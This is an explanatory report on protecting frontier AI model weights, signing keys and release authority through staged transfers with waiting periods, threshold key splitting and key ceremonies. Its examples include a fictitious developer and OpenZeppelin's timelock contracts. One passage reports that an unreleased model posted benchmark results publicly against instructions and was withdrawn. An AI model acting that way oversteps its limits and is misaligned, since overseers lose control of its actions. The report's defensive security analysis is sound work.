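# Staged, cancellable transfer of authority over frontier model weights and release keys

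## What is being controlled, and why an instant handover is dangerous

A staged transfer of authority passes control of something valuable from one holder to another in steps. Someone proposes the transfer, and other people can cancel it during a fixed waiting period. The new holder gains control and the old holder loses it only if that period ends without a cancellation. Banks, operators of internet infrastructure and firms that keep digital assets for clients already use such procedures. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable current AI models, could use one too, because control of their models depends on a few secrets and a few decisions.

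### Weights, keys and the right to release

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent what the model knows. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model on their own hardware and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on a model whose weights are public are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models that companies publish on purpose, but someone who steals a readable copy can run and alter the model in the same way.

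A developer that wants to keep its weights private stores them in encrypted form, and the weight key is the cryptographic key that decrypts a stored copy. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, while a modern encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, so some defences that protect the weights are useless for the key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, proposes a physical cap on the bandwidth leaving the enclosure where the weights sit, so that a thief who has beaten every other control still cannot carry the weights out. The cap would not stop a thief from taking the key, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper. A thief who has only the key still needs an encrypted copy of the weights, so the standard treats weights and cryptographic keys as two things to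 guard.

The signing key, by contrast, is used to certify that a model file or software release is genuine and approved, and a careful recipient checks the signature before loading anything. Whoever controls the key can pass off a tampered file as the official one, but cannot use the key to read the weights directly. A signing key can still give indirect access to the weights. Under the draft standard, only signed code may run on the machines that have direct access to them, so a person who controlled the key for signing that code could approve a program that copies the weights.

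Release authority is the recognised right to decide that a model may be deployed, shared or published. It involves no secret, and a board might give it to a chief executive or a committee.

Different people may hold these powers. An infrastructure engineer may use the weight key every week to load a model onto servers but have no right to release the model, while the chief executive who has that right may never have used a key. Anyone who has the key can decrypt the weights, with or without permission, so a rule about who may order a release does not by itself stop the engineer from making a copy. Developers' safety policies make a similar distinction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found separate commitments on securing weights and on safeguards for deployment.

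A company can also hold a model for a long time before releasing it. In July 2026 Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described how companies use powerful models internally well before the public sees them, sometimes without the usual guardrails, and warned that an insider with privileged access could hand the weights to a foreign government. Such a theft could happen before anyone has exercised release authority over the model, and would not require it.

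### Which misuse a company can undo

Some bad decisions about authority are reversible. If a board appoints the wrong person as a key-holder, it can remove that person. If someone with release authority deploys a model too early on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off. OpenAI did roughly this in 2026 with an unreleased model. Transformer reports that the company withdrew it from internal use after the model posted benchmark results publicly against instructions, among other things, and restored it once the safeguards had improved. Reversing a decision doesn't undo the harm already done, but the developer still has control of the model.

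Misuse of a signing key is only partly reversible. The developer can announce that the old key is no longer valid and sign future releases with a new one, but it cannot remove forged releases from every machine that has already accepted them. Anyone who misses the announcement will also keep trusting the old key.

A leak of model weights cannot be reversed. A readable copy is identical to the original, and whoever holds it can duplicate it at will. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral. The same report explains that a thief avoids the cost of training, which had reportedly reached $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which they might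 infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

Legal pressure can sometimes limit the spread of a copy. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether takedown requests work. A hosting company may well comply with such a request, but a foreign intelligence service with its own machines has no reason to. The agency also notes that people who run a model themselves need not share data with its developer, which limits the developer's ability to see how they use it.

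A mistake about who holds authority can be easy to correct or permanent, depending on whether the wrong holder obtains a readable copy of the weights. That can happen quickly. With no cap on outbound data, a two-terabyte file transfers in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

### How an instant handover fails

Suppose a single administrator account can edit the list of people entitled to use the weight key, and changes take effect at once. An attacker steals the password at night, adds an accomplice to the list and deletes everyone else. By morning, the people who would have objected no longer have any authority in the system to do so. A forged email from the chief executive to an obedient administrator would have the same result, as would a threat against the administrator's family or a sincere order from a director who has misunderstood which model the order covers.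 In each case, a single event completes the transfer before anyone else learns of it.

The remedy is to add a waiting period before the handover. It starts when someone files a proposal, a recorded request for one exactly specified transfer. During this period, the present holders keep their authority, and everyone entitled to object learns of the proposal. If enough of them cancel it, the transfer does not happen. Otherwise, when the period ends, the new holder gains the authority and the old holder loses it.

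The delay gives other people time to notice and act, and it is worthless if they do neither. It also applies only to a change of holder. Someone who already holds a weight key can misuse it immediately without proposing a transfer. To guard against that, a company needs multi-party authorisation, meaning the system will not carry out an action until two or more people have approved it. Delay is harmful when the transfer is meant to remove a dishonest holder, because that person keeps their access while everyone waits. Some narrow power to act faster is therefore hard to avoid, but attackers may target that power too.

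### The attackers

The protection a developer needs depends on which attackers it expects to face. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matches each class with a security level (SL) meant to withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends this work from weights to research know-how, using the same scale.

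| Class | Resources behind one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and real access | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates or insiders |
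| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading state agencies |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states |

RAND lists measures for each security level, and several concern keys directly. SL2 requires the developer to keep all its keys in a key management system, though the threat model at that level still excludes insiders. SL3 adds multi-party authorisation for sensitive operations on the weights and a programme against insider threats. SL4 adds an enforced "time-buffered review" as a monitoring measure, which is similar to the waiting period. SL5 includes what RAND calls an irrecoverable key policy, meaning that people who lose a key have no other way to get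 it back. This policy removes a route that thieves could exploit, but the company can't use that route either, so it would depend more on transferring its keys correctly.

Current security seems to be in the middle of the scale at best. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level where protection against insiders begins. The claim rests on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the task force behind the 2026 draft standard wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

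Attackers in the two strongest classes have a year or more to spend, so a waiting period of days or weeks will not outlast them. It can still force those who want formal control to file a proposal that other people see. They may instead steal a copy quietly, in which case the outcome depends on the strength of the ordinary security.

### Four ways a person can fail

Technical intrusion is only part of the problem, since people approve transfers and people hold keys. Four human threats matter for a staged transfer.

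A dishonest insider has legitimate access and abuses it deliberately. In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, and the Justice Department charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia while in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him. These allegations are unproven and concern conversations and travel plans, not weights or keys, but they involve someone who was already inside the company.

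The deceived approver is honest but mistaken. An attacker shows them a false instruction or a screen that looks genuine, and obtains a real approval for something they never meant to allow. This takes little skill. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) as feasible even for OC1 attackers. Their ratings concern the theft of research know-how, but tricking someone into signing takes much the same skill as tricking them into revealing a secret. Delay helps more here than in any other case, because a deceived person who learns the truth on day three will want to cancel.

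A coerced key-holder knows what is happening and complies under threat. Both RAND reports list extortion among the attack methods, and the SL5 measures include personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. RAND also warns that companies in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power on their own soil will find it much harder to secure their weights than the rest of its analysis implies. A threat that lasts as long as the waiting period can also stop the key-holder from cancelling the transfer, so someone else must be able to cancel it.

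Finally, a key-holder may resign, be dismissed, fall out with the company or die, and their key or share of a key may still work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to the list of attack routes specifically for know-how, which people remember after they leave. Keys are easier to deal with in one respect, because a company can replace them, but it must do so every time a key-holder leaves. The 2026 draft standard provides for restrictions on key personnel after their employment ends, but a promise not to misuse a key gives weaker protection than disabling the key.

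### The example: seven key-holders

This report tests these ideas on a fictitious developer, Northmere. It has seven key-holders: the chief executive, the heads of security, research and infrastructure, two non-executive directors and one outside trustee. Any four of the seven can approve a proposal to transfer the weight key, the signing key or release authority. The transfer then waits 14 days, and any three of the seven can cancel it before execution. The numbers are illustrative, and later sections test them.

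Any four of the seven key-holders can approve a transfer, and any three can cancel it during the 14-day waiting period. An attacker who controls four key-holders can therefore start a transfer but cannot count on finishing it, because the other three can cancel. If the attacker controls five, the two honest holders left are too few to cancel. The wait therefore raises the number of people an attacker must control from four to five, provided that the three honest holders hear about the proposal, understand it and can reach the system within 14 days, and that the four cannot bypass the waiting period.

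The drawback of the cancellation rule is that it makes obstruction easier. Blocking a transfer at Northmere would take four key-holders refusing to approve it without the rule, but only three with it. Those three can block each new attempt, even when the purpose of the transfer is to remove them.

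## How a staged transfer works, step by step

A staged transfer is a state machine, which is a set of states a proposal can be in and rules for moving between them. Before anyone files a proposal, the state is "none". The proposal is "proposed" while key-holders are approving it, "waiting" once enough have approved, and "ready" when the waiting period has ended. It finishes as "executed", "cancelled" or "expired".

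At Northmere, the 14 days start when the fourth key-holder approves. In this example, a proposal expires if four key-holders have not approved it within 7 days of filing, or if the new holder does not accept within 7 days after it becomes ready.

| Change of state | Who or what causes it | What the system checks | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to proposed | Any key-holder | The filer is a key-holder, and the proposal is complete and new | The full proposal, the filer and the time |
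| Proposed to waiting | The fourth key-holder to approve | Four different key-holders approved this exact proposal in time | Each approval, and the dates on which the transfer becomes ready and expires |
| Waiting to ready | The clock | 14 days have passed | Nothing new, since the date is already on record |
| Ready to executed | The new holder, by accepting | The proposal has not expired, and the new holder controls the new credential | The acceptance, both holders and the time |
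| Proposed, waiting or ready to cancelled | The third key-holder to object | Three different key-holders objected before execution | Each objection and its time |
| Proposed or ready to expired | The clock | The 7-day limit has passed | Nothing new |

The short program below implements the same rules. In it, `require` stops the action if the condition after it is false. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The salt is a random number that distinguishes two otherwise identical proposals.

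```
propose(transfer, salt):
    require caller is a key-holder
    id = hash(transfer, salt)
    require id is new
    state[id] = PROPOSED
    approve_by[id] = now + 7 days

approve(id):
    require caller is a key-holder who has not approved id
    require state[id] == PROPOSED and now < approve_by[id]
    record the approval
    if id has 4 approvals:
        ready_at[id] = now + 14 days
        expires_at[id] = ready_at[id] + 7 days
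        state[id] = WAITING

object(id):
    require caller is a key-holder who has not objected to id
    require state[id] is PROPOSED or WAITING
    record the objection
    if id has 3 objections: state[id] = CANCELLED

accept(id, signature):
    require state[id] == WAITING
    require ready_at[id] <= now < expires_at[id]
    require signature on id matches the new holder's credential
    state[id] = EXECUTED
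    replace the old holder with the new holder in one step
```

The program uses the clock to work out whether a transfer is "ready" or "expired" rather than storing either status, so nobody has to do anything when the 14 days end.

### TimelockController: separate roles for proposing, cancelling and executing

Blockchain developers have published working versions of this mechanism. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. OpenZeppelin, which publishes open-source smart contracts, released one called TimelockController in November 2020. A project gives TimelockController the administrative rights over its other contracts. Anyone who wants to use those rights must then schedule the action and wait before carrying it out.

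A proposer calls the function `schedule` with five details: the contract to act on, any money to send, the instructions, any earlier action that must come first, and a salt. OpenZeppelin's code hashes these into an identifier. It rejects an identifier that is already in use and any delay below the minimum, then stores the time at which the action becomes ready. Whoever installs the contract must choose the minimum, which can be zero. A proposer can request a longer delay for an individual action. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control* suggests weeks or even months for replacing a contract's code, while a few days might be enough for a smaller change.

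A canceller can call `cancel` at any time before execution, which deletes the stored time. Once the action is ready, an executor can call `execute`. The code checks the time and any required earlier action, carries out the instructions, and marks the action as done. The installer can let anyone act as executor, because executors can only trigger what a proposer has already scheduled.

OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* lists four states: Unset, Waiting, Ready and Done. It has no "proposed" state because approvals happen elsewhere, typically in a shared account that needs several signatures. Northmere could reproduce its rules by making a four-of-seven account the proposer and a three-of-seven account a canceller. It would have to give the second account the power to cancel itself, since the standard installation lets only proposers cancel.

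One of OpenZeppelin's main reasons for the delay is that it lets users of a financial contract withdraw their money before a change they dislike, even if they can't stop the change. Nobody can escape the effects of a leaked model this way, so at Northmere the delay protects people only by giving time to cancel the transfer.

### AccessControlDefaultAdminRules: begin, accept, cancel

OpenZeppelin's simplest ownership contract, Ownable, transfers control at once. If the owner enters the wrong account, control goes to someone who may be unable to use it or give it back. A variant, Ownable2Step, requires the new owner to accept before the transfer takes effect, but has no waiting period.

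AccessControlDefaultAdminRules adds the wait. It protects the most powerful role in a contract, the default administrator, who can normally grant and revoke all the other roles. Under OpenZeppelin's code only one account can have this role at a time, and a transfer uses three functions:

- `beginDefaultAdminTransfer` lets the current administrator name a successor and starts the wait.
- `acceptDefaultAdminTransfer` lets the successor, and nobody else, complete the transfer once the wait is over. The same step removes the old administrator and appoints the new one.
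- `cancelDefaultAdminTransfer` lets the current administrator call the transfer off at any time before the successor accepts.

The installer chooses the length of the wait, and the documentation's example uses three days.

The code delays any reduction in the waiting period, so an administrator can't avoid a 10-day wait by cutting it to zero before starting the transfer. If the current delay is *d* and the new one is a shorter *d′*, the change takes effect after *d* − *d′*. A transfer that starts at that moment takes another *d′*, so the total is (*d* − *d′*) + *d′* = *d*, the same as without the change. For example, cutting the delay from 10 days to 3 takes 7 days, and the transfer takes 3 more.

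An increase in the delay takes effect after the new delay has passed or after 5 days, whichever is sooner. The 5-day default, which developers can change, allows time to correct typing errors. The code counts in seconds, so an administrator who entered three days in milliseconds would request a delay of 3,000 days. If they noticed the mistake before the increase took effect, they could cancel it by calling `rollbackDefaultAdminDelay`.

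This contract suits an honest administrator who might make a mistake, but it offers little protection against a dishonest or coerced one because nobody else can cancel the transfer. Northmere's design therefore combines the separate power to cancel used in TimelockController with the acceptance step used in AccessControlDefaultAdminRules.

### Design rules and the attacks they stop

Key-holders must approve the exact content of a transfer. If four of them approve "give the weight key to the new head of security" and an administrator fills in the account afterwards, a dishonest administrator could enter their own. If the approvals instead cover a hash of every detail, including the new holder's credential, any substitution produces a different hash that nobody has approved. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a newer timelock, for the Sui blockchain, that also includes the timelock's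 own identity in the hash. Northmere would want the same if it ran a test copy of its system, because key-holders might approve practice transfers carelessly and an attacker could try to reuse those approvals on the real system. A hash does not help an approver who misunderstood the proposal.

An approval should also expire and work only once. Otherwise an attacker could get a reasonable transfer approved, wait a year and execute it after the intended holder has left on bad terms. TimelockController has this weakness because its scheduled actions never expire. The Sui version avoids it by limiting the time for execution, which the project can set at up to 60 days. IPOR, which provides software for managing pooled investments on a blockchain, allows 7 days, according to its *Timelocks and Execution Delays*. Northmere never reopens a finished proposal, but in TimelockController a cancelled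 action returns to Unset and a proposer can schedule the identical action again. If Northmere copied that, the four old approvals might count a second time.

The old holder must keep their authority until the transfer is executed. If filing a proposal suspended that authority, an attacker could lock out the rightful holder just by filing one. The system should also remove the old holder and add the new one in a single step. If these were separate steps and the process failed between them, it could leave nobody in control if the removal came first, or two holders if it came second.

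Before execution, the new holder has to prove that they control the new credential by signing the acceptance with it. This catches a mistyped credential or a lost security token while the old holder can still act. It also stops a saboteur from assigning the weight key to a credential that nobody has. The signature doesn't show who is using the credential, so the approvers still need to confirm in person or by phone that it belongs to the right individual.

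Nobody should be able to shorten the delay with immediate effect. TimelockController is stricter here than AccessControlDefaultAdminRules because a change to the minimum delay must go through the queue and wait out the current minimum. A later transfer must then wait out the new minimum as well. The same rule should cover indirect ways of shortening the delay. In IPOR's system, each account has its own delay, so an attacker with enough authority could remove an account's role and grant it again with no delay. IPOR blocks this by setting a minimum delay for each role, and lowering that minimum takes as long as any other change by the owner. At Northmere, the number of approvals, the number of objections and all the time limits should change only through the queue.

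Finally, every transfer must go through the queue. If anybody can edit the list of key-holders instantly, they can bypass it. AccessControlDefaultAdminRules prevents a similar bypass by blocking the use of the ordinary grant and revoke functions on the default administrator role. TimelockController can have an optional administrator who sets up the roles without any delay, and OpenZeppelin advises that administrator to give up the role after setup. If all the proposers or all the executors lose access after that, the contract stays locked permanently.

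A bug can also let someone bypass the delay. In August 2021 a security researcher found that an executor could take over TimelockController without waiting. The function for running a batch of actions checked whether the batch was ready only after running it. Normally this was harmless, because a failed check undid everything. But a dishonest executor could submit a batch that nobody had scheduled, in which the early actions set the minimum delay to zero and made the executor's account a proposer. That account then scheduled the same batch with no delay, so the batch was ready by the time the code checked it.

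OpenZeppelin identified 316 installed copies and rated 9 as critical, mostly because anyone could have taken them over. It found no assets at risk in those nine. The only use of the flaw it found was by a project's own team, to remove public access to the executor role. The repair added one check before the batch starts. OpenZeppelin reported that its tests covered every line of the contract, but they had missed the flaw, which was in the order of the steps. Northmere's program checks everything first, then marks the proposal as executed, and only then changes the holder.

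### A transfer at Northmere, day by day

Suppose Northmere plans to transfer the right to use the weight key from its head of infrastructure to its head of security. All times are UTC.

| Date in 2027 | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:00 | The head of infrastructure files the proposal and approves it | Proposed |
| 2 March, 15:00 | The head of research and a non-executive director approve | Proposed |
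| 3 March, 10:00 | The outside trustee gives the fourth approval, and the system notifies all seven key-holders | Waiting |
| 8 March, 11:00 | The chief executive objects, but two more objections would be needed | Waiting |
| 16 March, 18:00 | The head of security tries to accept, and the system rejects the attempt as too early | Waiting |
| 17 March, 10:00 | The 14 days end | Ready |
| 18 March, 09:30 | The head of security accepts with the new credential, and the head of infrastructure loses the right | Executed |

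The head of infrastructure could use the key as usual until 09:30 on 18 March. If the head of security had not accepted by 10:00 on 24 March, the proposal would have expired and the head of infrastructure would have kept the right.

Three weeks later, an attacker has stolen the credentials of the chief executive, the head of research, the head of infrastructure and one non-executive director. At 02:00 on 5 April the attacker files a proposal to move the weight key to an outside account, and by 02:10 it has four approvals. It will be ready at 02:10 on 19 April. The trustee reads the notification and phones the head of security, who knows nothing about the proposal. Both object that morning. The other non-executive director, who is travelling, objects at 08:15 on 7 April. This third objection cancels the proposal before the weight key has moved.

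Fifteen minutes later the attacker files the same transfer again with a new salt. The approvals and the 14 days start over, and the three honest key-holders have to object again. They can keep objecting, but they cannot end the attack by replacing the stolen credentials, because a replacement needs a fourth approval. Even if the real chief executive supplied it, the attacker could cancel the replacement with three of the stolen credentials.

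OpenZeppelin's *Governance* warns of this deadlock, which it calls a "proposer fight". Maple Finance's *GovernorTimelock*, the documentation for a blockchain lender's timelock, describes one solution, in which the canceller can stop ordinary proposals but not changes to roles. That rule would be dangerous at Northmere, because the attacker could use the four stolen credentials to remove the three honest key-holders, and nobody could object.

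### Running the machine without a blockchain

On a blockchain, many independent computers run the same code and keep the same record, so no single administrator can change either. A developer can't get the same protection for the weight key by storing it in a smart contract, because anyone can read what a public blockchain stores. Some other system has to hold the key and decide when to use it. Developers normally use a key-management service, which stores keys and carries out requests its policy allows.

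Phala, a cloud-computing company, combines the two. Its *Governance Operations* explains how several signers approve a change to the rules of its key-management service, such as which software the service should trust. The change then waits on a blockchain, typically for 24 to 72 hours on live systems, before anyone can execute it. The service reads the new rules the next time it checks the blockchain. This protects the rules and the waiting period from a dishonest administrator, but only while the service follows what is on the blockchain. Someone able to replace the service's software could bypass the rules.

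Northmere could run the whole transfer process inside its own service. The weight key would stay in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. The policy would name the current holder, the seven key-holders and the time limits. Each time a key-holder signed a request to propose, approve or object, the service would check the signature against the policy and add an entry to an append-only log, where existing entries can't be changed. Each entry would include a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would make it inconsistent with those after it. Once the new holder accepted, the service would update the policy and take decryption requests only from them.

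This arrangement gives the same results as a smart contract as long as nobody tampers with the clock, the log or the policy.

An administrator who can set the service's clock can end the waiting period by moving the date forward 14 days. Northmere could have the service compare several outside time sources and stop if they disagree. It could also require a dated signature from a computer that the outside trustee controls before any transfer goes through.

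An administrator with access to the log could erase an objection or hide a proposal from the people who would object to it. They could also revive a cancelled proposal by restoring a backup of the whole service from before the cancellation. Chained hashes don't prevent this, because an administrator can recompute the entire chain, and only someone who has kept an earlier hash can detect the change. The service should therefore send the latest hash to every key-holder after each entry. It should complete a transfer only if the trustee's copy matches, because the new holder could decrypt the weights before a later check found the discrepancy.

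The policy is the most direct target, because anyone who can edit it can delete the waiting period. Anyone who can replace the software that applies the policy can do the same, and that may include the engineers who maintain the service, the person who signs its updates and the owner of the company's cloud account. Northmere can send policy changes and software updates through the same 14-day queue, but urgent security repairs would then wait 14 days too, unless the company allowed an exception. It can also use attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running, so the trustee can check that it is the approved version.

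In many companies a single infrastructure team would run the clock, the log and the software. An attacker who took over that team's main administrator account could bypass the queue without controlling any of the seven key-holders. Northmere can make this harder by having the infrastructure team run the service, the security team control policy changes, and the trustee keep an independent clock and a copy of the log.

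## Dividing a key among several holders

At Northmere, four of the seven key-holders must approve a transfer. Software enforces this rule, but the weight key is stored whole in one device, so anyone who extracted it would need no approvals. A developer can reduce this risk by splitting the key under a t-of-n threshold, where any t of the n key-holders can use the key together but fewer cannot.

### Shamir's secret sharing

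The standard way to split a secret is a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, but many lines pass through a single point. The dealer, meaning the person or program that makes the shares, picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret. Each holder gets a different point on the line, so any two holders can work out the line and find the secret.

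This 2-of-3 example uses the prime field of the numbers 0 to 16, where every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is 5, and the dealer picks a random slope, 7, so the line is f(x) = 5 + 7x.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 7 × 1 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 + 7 × 2 = 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 + 7 × 3 = 26 | 9 |

Suppose holders 1 and 3 combine their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the height changes by 9 − 12 = −3, so the slope is −3/2. In this field, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. The slope is therefore −3 × 9 = −27, which is equivalent to 7. Moving back from x = 1 to x = 0 lowers the height by 7, which gives the secret, 12 − 7 = 5.

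Holder 1, working alone, knows only the number 12. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12. If it were 1, the slope would be 11, and each of the 17 possible secrets likewise matches exactly one slope. The dealer chose the slope at random, so the share gives no information about the secret, however powerful the holder's computer. Real systems use primes more than 70 digits long, because anyone could guess a number between 0 and 16.

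A higher threshold needs a curve with more terms. Four points determine a cubic, so a 4-of-7 scheme uses f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³, where s is the secret, and gives each of the seven holders one point on the curve. Any four holders can recover s by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weight for holder i, written λᵢ, is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other holders j taking part. In the small example, the weights for holders 1 and 3 are 10 and 8, and 10 × 12 + 8 × 9 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17.

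The dealer knows the whole secret. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, RFC 9591) requires holders to trust the dealer to generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential and delete them afterwards. A dealer could also hand out shares that don't lie on one curve, and nobody would notice until a recovery failed. Holders can catch this if the dealer publishes a commitment to each term of the curve, a value that lets them check their shares without revealing the secret. Holders can avoid a dealer by generating the key jointly.

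### Signing without rebuilding the key

To use a key split in this way, t holders normally send their shares to one machine, which rebuilds the key. The whole key is then in that machine's memory, where malware or a dishonest operator can copy it, and the copy works without any shares. This risk recurs every time the key is rebuilt.

Threshold signing removes the risk for signing keys because no one rebuilds the key. Each holder uses their share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one. FROST does this for Schnorr signatures, which include the Ed25519 signatures used in much current software.

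An ordinary Schnorr signature has one signer with a secret key s. The public key is P = sB, where B is a fixed public element of a mathematical group in which it is easy to compute sB from s but infeasible to recover s from sB. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, called a nonce, which is used only once. They compute R = rB, c = hash(R, P, m) and z = r + cs. The signature is the pair (R, z), and anyone can check it by testing whether zB = R + cP.

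FROST works because s appears in z only through multiplication and addition, and s is itself a weighted sum of the shares. If holder i has share sᵢ, signing goes as follows:

1. **Commitment.** Each participating holder picks two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ. They send Dᵢ = dᵢB and Eᵢ = eᵢB to a coordinator, a computer that relays messages and needs no secrets.
2. **Signing.** The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder computes a binding factor bᵢ by hashing the public key, the message, that list and their own number. They add up all the values Dᵢ + bᵢEᵢ to get R, compute c as above, and return zᵢ = dᵢ + bᵢeᵢ + λᵢsᵢc.

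The coordinator adds the zᵢ to get z. The terms λᵢsᵢ add up to s, so (R, z) is an ordinary Schnorr signature. The binding factors tie each holder's contribution to one message and one group of signers, which blocks forgeries that worked against earlier schemes.

Recipients check the result against a single public key, as they would for a single signer. If Northmere's signing key is an Ed25519 key, Northmere could therefore divide it among seven people without asking anyone to change their software. The division would achieve little if someone kept a copy of the old whole key.

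FROST protects the key only while the attacker controls fewer than t holders. A holder must also never reuse a nonce, because anyone who collects enough of that holder's contributions made with the same nonces can solve for the holder's share. A holder can block a signature by refusing to take part or by sending a bad value. The coordinator can identify a bad value and try again with other holders, so at Northmere four willing signers would still be enough. Connolly and colleagues note that FROST would not resist a quantum computer. They also recommend that holders check each message before signing it. Without that check, four honest holders at Northmere might sign a tampered model.

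The weight key is harder to protect this way because it decrypts instead of signing. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) uses a form of threshold decryption in which each party computes a partial decryption from its own share and another computer combines them. That form needs every party, so one lost share would block decryption permanently, but other schemes accept any t of the n parties. A developer could encrypt the weight key under a shared key, and the holders could then decrypt it together. However, the full weight key would then be on whichever machine loads the model, whereas a signature doesn't reveal the key that made it.

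### One device with several operators

A hardware security module (HSM) can store the whole key and block its use until enough operators present their credentials, usually smart cards. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the outsiders who help operate the internet's root key, explains that an HSM can destroy its key automatically if it detects tampering. The HSMs that hold the root key never connect to a network. This design works for many kinds of key, including one that decrypts weights, but a single flaw in the device could expose the whole key.

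| Design | What an attacker must seize to copy the key | What an attacker needs to misuse it without a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir shares, rebuilt for each use | t shares, or the machine that rebuilds the key | Control of that machine while it has the key |
| Threshold signing | t shares, or the dealer's machine during set-up | t holders who agree to sign or whom the attacker deceives |
| HSM with a quorum | The device and a way past its protections, or a backup and the means to decrypt it | Access to the device and t operators' credentials |

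The choice also affects the waiting period, because an HSM service can refuse to act until 14 days have passed, while key shares cannot enforce a delay. If Northmere gave its seven key-holders 4-of-7 shares of the weight key, any four could rebuild it in an afternoon without filing a proposal. Keeping the key in an HSM avoids this, but Northmere would still need a backup in case the device failed. If any four holders could decrypt the backup, they could use it to bypass the queue. A 5-of-7 rule for the backup would require five, the same number an attacker needs to defeat a cancellation.

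### How ICANN runs a key ceremony

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that software can detect altered records. The chain of signatures starts at the top of the system, the root zone. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, keeps the root's key-signing key as part of a function called IANA. PTI uses this key to sign a key belonging to the company Verisign, and Verisign uses its own key to sign the root zone's records. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, PTI usually signs Verisign's key at four ceremonies a year, each covering three months of Verisign's signatures.

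ICANN combines an HSM quorum for normal use with secret sharing for recovery. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out who must cooperate.

| Task | People needed |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Reach the HSMs and the cards that activate them | Also one of two safe controllers from each of two groups |
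| Open the deposit boxes and activate an HSM | Also three of seven crypto officers |
| Reach the encrypted backup | One ceremony administrator, one internal witness and one of two safe controllers from one group |
| Rebuild the key that decrypts the backup | Five of seven recovery key share holders |

Activating the root key takes at least seven people in four roles. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025), the administrator and the witness must escort each other into the safe room, while safe controllers need an escort at all times. The storage media must stay in numbered, tamper-evident bags whenever no trusted person is watching them.

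A month or two before a key signing ceremony, Verisign prepares a request that lists the public keys to sign, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). On the day, staff open the safe room and the safes, and the officers open deposit boxes with their own physical keys. They insert the smart cards from the boxes into the HSM one at a time. The participants compare hashes to confirm that they have the right request, the HSM signs it, and IANA sends the response to Verisign. A quorum of officers must stay while the HSM is active.

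IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN for every card to 11223344 and publishes it. Because the PIN isn't secret, security depends on keeping the cards on site behind the other barriers. If an officer's deposit-box key is lost or stolen, the card is still on site, and a thief with the key would still have to get into the building to reach it.

Outsiders can check that the people in the room follow a script, because IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, audit logs and photographs. External auditors attend, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 58* includes a recording of the live broadcast from El Segundo, California, in July 2025. An attacker would have to deceive these witnesses as well as recruit the required staff and officers. A developer could broadcast the signing of a model release in much the same way, though it would want to hide the layout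 of the rooms where it keeps its weights.

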